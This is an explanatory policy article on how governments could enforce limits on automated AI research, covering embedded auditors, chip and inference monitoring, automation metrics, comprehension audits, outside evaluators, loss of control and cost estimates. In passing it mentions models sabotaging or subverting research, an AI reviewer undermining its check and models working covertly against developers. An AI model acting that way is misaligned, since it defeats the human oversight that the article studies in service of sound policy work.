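Scher proposes placing full-time outside auditors in declared laboratories, like the resident inspectors that every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. They could compare what managers say with the experiments staff are running. A government could start this soon if it found enough qualified people, but the auditors would learn valuable trade secrets.

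Automated code review would reveal less to inspectors. An AI system would scan a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It might report that a program contains a forbidden kind of training algorithm without showing them the program. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs, but the tools are not ready for this job. That is because inspectors would have to confirm that the system had seen all the code, was competent and was not trying to undermine the check.

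Inspectors may not be able to detect a violation of a ban on automated research from the finished code, because a training method looks the same whether a person or an agent devised it. They would also need the agents' logs and the instructions staff sent to the agents.

A cheaper check would require several employees from different parts of a company to sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Each signatory is another person who would have to lie to hide a violation, though signatures would not stop a determined and well-organised cheat.

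### Watching chips and models

Agents do research through inference, so a rule against automated research would have to cover how labs use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Many AI companies already run automatic classifiers that check prompts and responses for forbidden uses. Adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the classifiers cover every chip would be much harder.

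Reading the content also intrudes on the privacy of everyone who uses the model. Inspectors could instead measure how much power and memory bandwidth the chips use. Cloud companies offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. These measurements might distinguish training from inference, but they would be much less useful for telling an agent that improves an AI system from one that repairs a bank's software. Most ways of checking chip use still need substantial development.

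Governments could also prevent labs from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would take good programming assistants away from everyone else too. It would not be completely reliable, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

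If such a model already exists, the remaining option is to stop its weights from spreading. Companies can improve their security, but Scher doubts it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### Measuring automation from the inside

A rule that permits some automated research needs a way to measure how much is happening. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures:

- Five come from experiments. They cover how well AI does research tasks alone, how it compares with people and mixed teams, how often a lab's oversight catches a model that has instructions to sabotage research, how models misbehave in tests, and how quickly the compute needed for a given result is falling.
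- Two come from staff surveys, which ask how much AI speeds up people's work and how far it influences major decisions, such as whether to start a training run.
- Three come from daily work. They track how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research.
- Four come from company records: the number and performance of researchers, the division of compute between activities, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and a list of what AI systems may do without approval.

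An inspector enforcing a compute quota would start by checking how a lab divides its compute. Labs already track this closely to control costs, though they don't all use the same categories. To enforce an approval rule, the inspector would start by comparing the list of permissions with the agents' logs, because the official rules may not match what staff allow.

The share of a lab's research budget that goes to compute is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. It could rise from 80% to 90% because agents have replaced people, because the lab has started a larger training run, or because chips have become more expensive.

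Many of the measures show automation only after it has happened, and they could also miss the most important change. If people do only one essential task, such as choosing the research direction, automating it would barely change the overall figures but could greatly speed up research.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate how much they automate if they feared regulation. They also consider figures on compute and major decisions highly sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and show lawmakers the trend, but they could not show which lab had broken a rule.

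### What embedded auditors would check

Approval rules also depend on the approvers understanding AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing this with something like an oral examination. Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a lab trains its models, and question the people responsible at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. Those questioned couldn't use AI to answer.

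For each important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person in the room would need to understand it thoroughly. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one knows. If the team failed to show the required understanding, the lab would have to hold back any system that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

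The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If 25% of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 90 audits if 5% would fail, and about 460 if 1% would. Auditors looking for rare failures would therefore have to choose projects with warning signs, such as a fall in human review. No lab has tried the method. It would show whether people understand the work they present, but it could miss research that a lab had not disclosed.

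Outside evaluators have begun to get some of the access inspectors would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company started giving a METR team employee-like access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

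Such access matters because tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. Such tests couldn't detect violations of a ban on automated research either, since a model's scores don't show whether people or AI systems did the work that produced it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo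 can establish it independently. An inspector enforcing a law would need more freedom, including the right to report a suspected violation to the government without the company's agreement.

These arrangements are voluntary, and none of them exists to enforce a limit on automated research. The evaluators may also depend on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the work of Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

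Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. A law that relies on inspectors would have to state clearly what staff may tell them.

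### How enforcement weakens with time

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett considers four reversible and six difficult to reverse. For example, inspectors could in principle recover chips from hidden sites. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model. His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help build another that causes a catastrophe.

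Better algorithms undermine any limit set at a fixed amount of compute. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² after five years, because 3⁵ is 243. On eight H100s, the training time would fall from 99 years to five months. To block the same models, MIRI's proposed threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹, which eight H100s could complete in 15 days.

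Efficiency may be rising much faster than that. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years | Time until eight H100s could train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
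| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.4 years |

The highest rate, a 60-fold gain each year, cannot continue for long, because after five years a single chip could train the model in about half a minute. The calculation also ignores limits on memory and data, and assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. If many improvements help mainly at large scale, a small secret cluster would catch up much more slowly than the table implies.

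Enforcement becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. A government could order the developer to delete the model, but no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

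Publicly releasing models makes violations harder to detect. According to the May 2026 estimate, models that anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones, and Scher similarly thinks the open-source community is perhaps several months behind. If that gap also applies to research ability, a closed model that could automate AI research would have a downloadable equivalent about four months later. Inspectors at a handful of labs would then no longer be able to monitor everyone who could automate research.

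Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because they would get no clear signal that they were about to lose control. That argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, but most of his proposals are modest. He wants governments to track advanced chips, keep the machinery for making them in few hands, develop ways to monitor them and require labs to report on their models' abilities. None of this would stop AI development, but his suggestion to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips would push more universities and small companies into renting from large cloud providers.

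### What restricting research changes

Restricting research would slow the efficiency gains that weaken a compute limit. The next table again starts with a model that takes 10²⁵ operations and assumes that, without a rule, efficiency triples each year. The second row uses the earlier estimate that a ban on automated research would slow a leading lab's research by a quarter to a half. The last two rows use Scher's guess about a ban on all frontier research and assume that efficiency improves in proportion to research effort.

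| Rule | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Training time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3-fold | 4 × 10²² | 5 months |
| No AI in research | 1.7- to 2.3-fold | 1.6 to 6.4 × 10²³ | 1.6 to 6.4 years |
| No frontier research, effort falls to 10% | 1.12-fold | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 57 years |
| No frontier research, effort falls to 1% | 1.01-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 94 years |

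Keeping AI out of research gives enforcers more time, but human researchers would still gradually weaken the compute limit. Only a ban that also covers them would come close to preserving the limit for decades. Such a ban would sacrifice far more knowledge and freedom of research than a rule on AI agents would.

The benefit would be smaller if the remaining researchers were unusually productive. Suppose cutting research effort by 90% reduces the flow of improvements by only about two thirds, because the researchers who stop had mostly been duplicating one another's work. Efficiency would then rise 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.12-fold, and the model would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations after five years. If AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, the 90% cut would not slow progress at all. A ban on human research therefore works much better if it starts before models that can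 do the research are widely available.

### What enforcement costs

Scher ranks the mechanisms by informally judging their costs and benefits but does not estimate how much they would cost. *The Closing Window* describes the costs of preparing now as relatively small but also gives no figure.

Some of the costs can be roughly estimated. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. Even 300 inspectors would cost little compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but that money is not only for audits.

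Monitoring every use of a model could be much more expensive. Suppose half of a $10 billion quarterly compute bill went on inference. If monitoring all of it added 20% to the compute used, as OpenAI's extra monitoring does, it would cost about $1 billion a quarter. The cost might be far lower, because labs already monitor some of this work for their own safety, and a simple classifier may need less compute.

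Neither Scher nor Barnett estimates the cost of adding tracking devices to new chips, finding chips already sold, or monitoring data centres in many countries. They also don't estimate the losses from stolen trade secrets or from legitimate research that inspectors stop by mistake. Beyond these financial costs, Scher warns that a government could use the same powers for political repression.

The largest cost could come from starting restrictions before good chip monitoring exists. Barnett describes a last resort in which countries switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors could do this with much simpler technology, but nobody could use the chips, even to run models the agreement allowed.
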